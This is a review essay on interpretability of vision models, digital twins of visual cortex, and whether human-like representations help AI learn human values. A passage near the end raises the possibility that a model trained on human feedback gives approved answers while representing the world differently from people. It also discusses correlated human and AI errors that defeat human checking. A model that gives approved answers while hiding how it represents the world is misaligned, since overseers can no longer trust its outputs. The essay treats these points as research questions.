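$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

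where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of 100 pixels, a response spread evenly over all of them scores 0, one spread over 25 pixels scores 0.56, one over 4 pixels scores 0.89, and a response at a single pixel scores 1.

It makes sense that compact features are easier to understand. If a feature responds only to a dog's ear, the heatmaps highlight the ear, but if it responds to the dog, the grass and the fence, a person has to guess what they have in common. Coarse similarity could also help, because a feature that groups dogs with cats matches a category people already have, while one that groups lizards with similarly textured fruit does not.

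### How much can six models show?

With only six models, each correlation is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.98 for the 0.84 on THINGS, and from about −0.24 to 0.97 for the 0.71 on Levels. The Levels result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the THINGS result.

Colin and colleagues compared nine properties with three interpretability scores, and six of the 27 correlations were significant. But the three scores are closely related, so it is more accurate to say that two of the nine properties correlated significantly with interpretability. If the properties were independent of one another and none had a real link with interpretability, two or more would still reach significance about 7% of the time.

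The non-significant results are equally uncertain. Colin and colleagues describe interpretability as orthogonal to performance, but its correlations with accuracy on ImageNet and at labelling regions are all between −0.48 and −0.77. These figures are compatible with either no relation or a strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to interpret.

Another weakness in the evidence for image locality is that RISE heatmaps determine both a feature's locality and the score for each click, so a noisy heatmap could lower both. Agreement between descriptions is scored without heatmaps, and its correlation with locality is lower (0.82, $p$ = 0.048). But participants still had the heatmaps as clues, so this correlation may partly reflect compact features being easier to illustrate.

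Labels could also explain both interpretability and the properties that go with it. Training on labels encourages a model to develop features for recognisable objects and their parts. Such features would be compact and easy to name, and might also sort pictures into the categories people use. The test also favours models trained on labels, because it selects features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 8 points higher on clicks than SigLIP and DINOv2, although neither CLIP nor DINOv3 is an ImageNet classifier.

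Another possible explanation is how much of each model's activity the autoencoders reproduced. They reproduced 90% of the variance for SigLIP but only about 72% for each supervised model. Across the six models, this percentage correlates at −0.76 with click scores and −0.94 with plausibility. An autoencoder that omits more of a model's activity might omit the parts that are hardest to understand. Colin and colleagues point out that ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly equal percentages but different click scores, so this can't fully explain the scores either. Still, this example shows that another property can easily produce a strong correlation across six models.

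The result for coarse similarity also seems to conflict with the AligNet study by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues. Before AligNet training, their DINOv2 agreed with people on THINGS much more often than their ViT-B did. Colin and colleagues found the highest click score for ViT-B and the lowest for DINOv2. If DINOv2 really agrees with people more than ViT-B does, the correlation between coarse similarity and the click scores can't exceed 0.57, whatever the other four models' similarity scores are. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, different layers or different ways of scoring similarity. Until researchers find the reason, the 0.84 correlation is weak support for training models on human similarity judgements to make them interpretable.

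Developers trained DINOv3 with an objective that promotes local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher on clicks than DINOv2. This seems to support image locality, but the two models differ in other ways. A controlled test would train the same model with and without that objective.

### Locality in the picture and on the sheet

The result for image locality does not show that topographic models are easier to understand, because topographic training promotes a different property, sheet locality. Image locality concerns where in a picture a feature responds, whereas sheet locality means that related units lie close together on the model's sheet. A feature for dogs' ears could involve units scattered across the sheet, and a tight cluster of units could respond to an entire landscape.

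Rearranging a model's units, with the weights moved to match, changes sheet locality but leaves every heatmap the same, so people would get the same click scores. A topographic loss could still affect image locality by changing the features, but none of the six models was topographic. The patching experiment by Ranka and colleagues doesn't show whether it would, because it measured the units' influence on the output, not where in a picture they respond.

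### Shrinking a model of a neuron

A model that predicts neurons well can be almost as hard to understand as the brain. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, tried to solve this problem by making such models much smaller. In the 2023 preprint by Cowley, Stan and colleagues, the procedure for macaque V4 was as follows:

1. They recorded neurons in three monkeys over 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures in each.
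2. They trained a large group of networks, which took features from ResNet-50 as input, to predict the neurons' responses.
3. They ran 12 million photographs through this large model and, for each neuron, trained a small network to copy its predictions.
4. They removed the filters that contributed least, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5%.

| Model | Variance explained in V4 neurons |
|---|---|
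| ResNet-50 features with a linear fit | 45% |
| Large model | 60% |
| Compact models | 55% |

The large model had about 150,000 filters, while the compact models had a median of 164. The preprint gives the reduction in parameters as 5,000-fold, but a news report on the published version is titled *Shrinking an AI Vision Model 1,000-Fold*. Copying the large model was essential, because small networks trained directly on the recordings explained only 11% of the variance.

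The compact models also passed some tests on living neurons. The photographs that the models predicted would excite a neuron most produced about 2.4 times its average response. Small changes to a photograph, computed from the models, raised or lowered the response as predicted. Synthetic pictures produced responses about as strong as the best photographs did, although the models had predicted stronger ones. The models therefore overestimated responses to pictures unlike those they were trained on.

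The models had so few filters that Cowley and colleagues could draw a whole model in one diagram and analyze its parts. Models of different neurons had similar filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how they combined them later. In a model of a neuron that prefers dots, the researchers worked out how this combination detects dots. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* proposes this mechanism as a hypothesis about real circuits that neuroscientists can test. The published study also found that models of V1 and IT could be much smaller.

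This is good evidence that an accurate model of a single neuron can be simple enough to understand, though it does not show that the neuron works in the same way. The two models are about equally brain-like, explaining 60% and 55% of the variance, but only the smaller one is small enough for people to work out how it produces its output.

The result may not extend to complete vision models. A compact model predicts a single number for each picture, its neuron's response, whereas a general vision model must tell thousands of things apart. Even if every neuron had its own simple model, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

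### Accurate but opaque digital twins

A digital twin of cortex is a network trained on recordings to predict how particular neurons will respond to new stimuli. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) say in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that these networks are the most accurate models of what neurons respond to but "remain opaque".

Their solution was to describe neurons in words. They used digital twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 to search 1.2 million photographs for the 15 that should activate each neuron most and the 15 that should activate it least. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote captions for these photographs and summarised what each set had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the summaries, and each twin predicted its neuron's response to them.

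For 96.1% of V4 neurons, pictures based on the description of what activates the neuron produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural photographs. Random photographs did so for about 10%. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because simple patterns are harder to put into words.

These predictions come from the same twins that were used to choose the original photographs. If a twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to fur, the chosen photographs will show furry animals, and the twin will also predict that new pictures of fur activate the neuron. Only recordings from the real neuron could expose the error. A description can also pass the test while being too specific. For example, "an orange car wheel" will produce pictures that activate a neuron that responds to any orange curve.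 Even a correct description would identify what a neuron responds to but not how the network computes the response.

Twins that predict neurons equally well can also differ in their internal activity. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight kinds of twin on V1 recordings from freely moving mice. Two kinds predicted the neurons about equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But a simple classifier could identify the angle of stripes from the first kind's internal activity 77.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the second. Each kind was trained only three times, and the second kind's results varied considerably, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

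Still, across the eight kinds, better predictors tended to carry more accessible information about angle (a correlation of 0.79) and contrast (0.88). A high prediction score can therefore be a reason to examine a twin's internal activity, but it can't replace that examination. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* similarly argues that researchers need interpretability tools to understand language models, even those with high brain scores.

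### Does predicting the brain help to explain it?

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. They disagreed over whether AI models that can predict brain activity will also help to explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large models of this kind in 2026. Stanford's project will collect training data over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is useful or feasible.

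One argument for such models is that researchers can learn from a model they don't fully understand. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a digital twin of mouse cortex that helped reveal which neurons connect. Scientists already knew that similar neurons tend to connect. The twin helped them separate two kinds of similarity, and they found that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to the same stimulus than if they respond to the same part of the visual field. People can understand this rule without knowing how the twin makes its predictions. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), Mineault writes that advances in AI have helped give neuroscientists better tools and models for understanding the brain.

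The opposing argument is that prediction may never lead to an explanation people can use. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares these models with Newton's laws, which you can use to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A model with a huge number of parameters might have no such short description. The wiring rule only partly answers this objection, because it explains one fact about cortex and not how cortex recognises a face.

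The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether researchers can simplify accurate models without losing much accuracy. Cowley and colleagues have shown that they can for models of single neurons in V4. Nobody has yet done the same for the whole ventral stream, and it may not be possible, since recognising thousands of objects could require thousands of separate features, however researchers describe them.

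The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies, so models of brain function should take the body into account. The compact models predict how V4 neurons respond to photographs without including a body, but a model may need one to explain why cortex has the features it has. Cortinovis and colleagues, for example, suggested that networks might have to handle objects before they represent hands and tools as alike. If so, a model trained on recordings from the relevant neurons could predict their responses well without explaining why they came to respond that way.

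## Does seeing as people do bear on acting as people want?

Teaching a model what people want can be easier if the model sees as people do, but seeing that way doesn't determine what the model will do. The most direct evidence for a link comes from experiments that used written descriptions of actions, not pictures.

### Why shared concepts could help

Suppose an engineer trains a warehouse robot never to drive towards a person, using a few hundred photographs of people. Then someone walks past carrying a mattress that hides everything but their legs. The rule covers this case without further training if the robot's vision model treats the view as similar to other views of people. But if the model treats it as similar to furniture, the robot can follow its rule and still hit the person. A rule against causing "harm" also depends on which cases the model treats as similar, because nobody can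 define harm by listing every case.

Concepts also matter when a machine has to work out what people want from what they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the building will conclude that she prefers fast food. A better observer infers her preferences $R$ and her understanding of the situation $C$ together from her behaviour $b$:

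$$P(R, C \mid b) \propto P(b \mid R, C) \, P(R, C)$$

If the observer starts with even odds on both her preference and her knowledge of the building, the trip to the restaurant lowers the probability that she prefers the bakery from one half to one third. For the observer who assumes she knows the building, it falls to zero.

Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of observer on simulated walks through small mazes. In the hardest case, the walker hadn't noticed some shortcuts, and without them could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The observer that ignored the walker's understanding confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the other inferred the correct one. When 100 people judged the same walks, their answers were closer to the second observer's.

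This shows that a machine needs to know which concepts a person is using, but not that its own concepts must be the same. The successful observer knew about the shortcuts and the walker did not, so the observer needed a richer picture of the maze.

### Learning which actions people approve of

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the link between shared representations and values most directly. Their agents predict the value of a new action from its similarity to actions that people have already rated. Suppose an agent steals candy and receives a score of −10, where 0 is neutral. If it rates the similarity between stealing candy and stealing a bicycle at 0.8, it predicts −8 for the bicycle and avoids stealing it. If it rates the similarity at 0.1, it predicts −1 and may have to steal the bicycle to learn the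 actual score.

The experiment worked as follows:

1. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a day off after a month of hard exercise.
2. They asked 200 people how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 to rate the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, fairness and honesty.
3. They obtained similarities for the same pairs from 20 language models, and gave each model's similarities to a simple learning agent that couldn't change them.
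4. The agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with ten on offer each time. After each choice it received the average human rating, with a little noise, as its reward.
5. It then made 1,000 choices among the other 25 actions without any feedback.

On the new actions, agents with more human-like similarities chose more moral actions (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer immoral choices (those rated below 50; −0.69). Similarities between familiar and new actions mattered more than those among familiar ones, as the theory predicts. During learning, the more human-like agents also earned higher average scores (0.36) but made slightly more immoral choices (0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these were just below the cutoff, and that seriously immoral choices became rarer.

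The reported $p$ values, nearly all below 0.0001, seem to have been calculated as if repeated runs with one language model were independent. Across 20 models, a correlation of 0.63 would still be significant, but one of 0.36 would not. Wynn and colleagues give better evidence of cause in another experiment, where gradually shifting each model's similarities towards the human ones improved every model's performance.

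They also gave agents the human similarities themselves and compared these with similarities based only on the length of each description. The table shows the results for new actions.

| Value | Average score, human similarities | Bad choices per 1,000 | Average score, length similarities | Bad choices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 85 | 3 | 51 | 430 |
| Morality | 71 | 18 | 52 | 438 |
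| Honesty | 72 | 75 | 48 | 547 |
| Compassion | 58 | 410 | 40 | 562 |

Human similarities helped with every value, but the agent still made many uncompassionate choices, perhaps because few of the available actions were compassionate. More human-like agents were no better at predicting how difficult people would find new actions, the one clear exception among the ten ratings. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

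Nine chatbots that chose actions directly did much better than the simple agents. Most averaged less than one immoral choice during learning, and the correlation between human-likeness and reward was only 0.1. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the chatbots' extensive training on human preferences. The scores were nearly perfect, so they varied too little for human-likeness to explain much. But the result also suggests that developers can teach a model common moral judgements without first making its similarity judgements more human.

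More recent work on language models supports the idea that a model trained on one value tends to pick up similar ones. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measured how training a model on one value changes its tendency towards others. The similarity between two values in the model's activity helped to predict how training on one would affect the other. But values that are similar in the model's activity may not be the ones people consider similar.

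### From written actions to pictures

The similarity ratings in the Wynn experiment probably already contain moral information, since people may call two thefts alike partly because both are wrong. People are much less likely to think about right and wrong when they decide whether a cat is more like a dog or a candelabra, so a vision model that matches those judgements may have learned little that bears on values. Wynn and colleagues also point out that, apart from goals such as fairness, an image classifier has no clear values to learn beyond its task. Their agents choose actions, whereas most vision models that researchers compare with brains only describe pictures.

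Robots that act on what they see are a closer test. *What Matters to You?* (2023) used people's preferences between robot behaviours to adjust a robot's visual representation, then based the robot's reward on that representation. The robot learned the preferred behaviour from little feedback, and the reward also worked for robots with different bodies. However, the researchers trained the representation on what users wanted, not on which images looked alike to them. A person who wants a cup moved safely may care about its distance from the table's edge but not its colour, though both affect how similar two pictures look.

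Pictures can even be alike in kind and opposite in value. A photograph of someone stroking a dog resembles one of someone kicking a dog more than it resembles one of friends sharing a meal. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, therefore added moral labels to CLIP's training on captioned pictures. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of moral labels for a picture and a caption, their moral similarity is

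$$2\,\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} - 1.$$

If the stroked dog and the meal are labelled only "care" and the kicked dog only "harm", the pair of dogs scores −1 and the pair made up of the stroked dog and the meal scores 1. The labels came from a classifier trained on 2,941 pictures rated by 2,716 people. Condez and colleagues report that training on explicit moral labels improved the model's handling of moral content in both pictures and text.

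An earlier study, *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), used the same rated pictures to make CLIP flag inappropriate images. This shows that a general vision model can learn a rough category of harmful content from a few thousand examples. Someone could use such a filter to remove violent pictures or to collect them.

### What brain data might add

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) present the broadest case for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They argue that a system without human concepts may misread human instructions in unfamiliar situations, and that good models of the human senses would help it predict how people will react to what they see. They also propose training AI on brain recordings, which might contain information about how a person reached a decision as well as the decision itself. Such training could be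 most useful for things that are hard to label, such as moral judgements, intentions and trust.

Their claims for vision are mostly about robustness. They list copying the brain's sensory systems as a way to help AI cope with unexpected inputs, not to give it the right goals. Even for robustness, they found only limited scope for using brain data directly to improve models. In a simulation, they used a robust artificial network in place of the brain and trained other networks to match its representations. With the least training data, accuracy on adversarially altered inputs rose from 45% to 62%, but ordinary adversarial training reached 68%. In a second simulation, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the recordings.

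The evidence on values was weaker still. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear case in which training on brain data had improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety. One attempt to train language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions had found no effect, possibly because there was too little data. Asking people is also a faster way to get information. Mineault and colleagues estimate that speech carries about 39 bits per second, while the best fMRI result they list is about 7. To be worth collecting, brain data would have to provide something that people can't easily say or show.

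Later work has not filled this gap. *BIRD* (2025) notes that training on brain recordings has improved robustness moderately, but that the gains generalise poorly. It uses a well-behaved AI model as the teacher instead. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes that AI borrow the brain's use of actions, reusable parts and memories of events, which goes well beyond vision. A 2026 project described on Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef* page aims to measure the distance between AI representations and human imagination as a safety test, but it is still a plan.

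Marblestone and Payne, two of the roadmap's contributors, have since raised a more basic problem. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, they say that existing detailed maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. A perfect copy of the ventral stream would lack these structures too.

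*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that treating brain recordings as general training material for AI will increase the incentive to collect them outside clinics and laboratories.

### The same concepts with different goals

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dimensions of Disagreement* that a difference in judgement doesn't imply a difference in representation, or the reverse. A logger and a conservationist can agree on which trees make up a forest and disagree about cutting them down. Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system predicted nearly the same positions for the planets as those who put the Sun there.

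In agents like those in the Wynn experiment, the similarities determine how far an agent generalizes what it learns, while the rewards determine what it learns. If someone reversed every score, so that harmful actions earned the highest rewards, every prediction would also reverse, and the agent with the most human-like similarities would be the best at finding new ways to do harm. Human-like representations therefore make both human values and their opposites easier to learn.

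### Biases and shared mistakes

People are usually worse at telling apart faces from other ethnic groups than from their own. A face recogniser that matched human judgements perfectly would have the same weakness, and could lead the police to misidentify people from some groups more often than others. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people are biased, easily manipulated and prone to war. They recommend copying only selected abilities, such as robust perception and cooperation, and add that the right values for an AI system may differ from human ones.

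Even harmless human mistakes become a problem when people are supposed to catch a model's errors. Suppose a person and a model are each wrong on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of images. If they make the same errors, both will be wrong on 10%, and the person will catch none of the model's errors.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found an advantage in combining human and AI answers, because people and models make different errors. On questions about safety topics such as deception and bias, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%. A perfect judge choosing between the human answer and a model's would have been right 78–79% of the time, compared with 75% when choosing between two models. But *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of people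 and language models tend to be correlated, and that prompting the models to think differently didn't reliably change this.

### Rare cases

Mineault and colleagues give the example of a child running into the street during a snowstorm while a traffic light is broken. A similarity score averaged over ordinary photographs barely reflects how a model handles such a case. Suppose a test has 10,000 pictures, ten of which show dangerous situations. A model that agrees with people on 95% of the ordinary pictures and none of the dangerous ones scores 94.9%. If it also agreed on all ten dangerous ones, it would score 95.0%.

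Testing the dangerous cases separately would help, but it takes many pictures. For each kind of case, researchers need about 300 varied examples with no disagreements to be 95% confident that a model disagrees with people less than 1% of the time. THINGS can't provide these examples because it consists of photographs of objects, and danger usually depends on what is happening. Agreement with people also isn't always the right standard, since a driver may fail to see the child too.

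### The benefits that remain

Needing less feedback helps when people share a concept and someone has already decided what the system should do with it. The warehouse robot's engineer, for example, has chosen the rule, and human-like categories help that rule cover cases missing from the training pictures. This fits the evidence that some human-like models learn well from few examples. The engineer still has to test the robot on people in unusual clothes, positions and lighting.

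Comparing a model's representations with people's could also reveal differences that don't show up in the model's answers. Oktar and colleagues worry that training on human feedback can teach a model to give approved answers while representing the world very differently from people. If a driving model gave the right answer for every test picture but grouped wheelchair users with shopping trolleys, developers who saw that grouping would know where to look for failures. A list of such odd groupings would be more useful than an overall similarity score.

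It also helps if people can anticipate a model's errors. If a vehicle's vision model struggles in fog, as people do, its operators will know to slow down. They probably won't expect it to fail when a road sign has a small sticker on it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested how people respond to errors on tasks that are easy or hard for humans. In an exploratory analysis, task difficulty mattered mainly for participants who rarely followed news and other content about AI. The study also points out that people can understand a tool's limits without the tool being human-like. A clear warning about stickers might work as well as more human-like vision.

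Human-like errors are therefore most useful when people must decide in advance where to use a model, and least useful when they check each answer. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a similar conflict between earning people's trust by agreeing with them and correcting their mistakes. It finds that no single model can be best at both in every situation, and proposes switching between a model trained to agree and one trained to correct errors.
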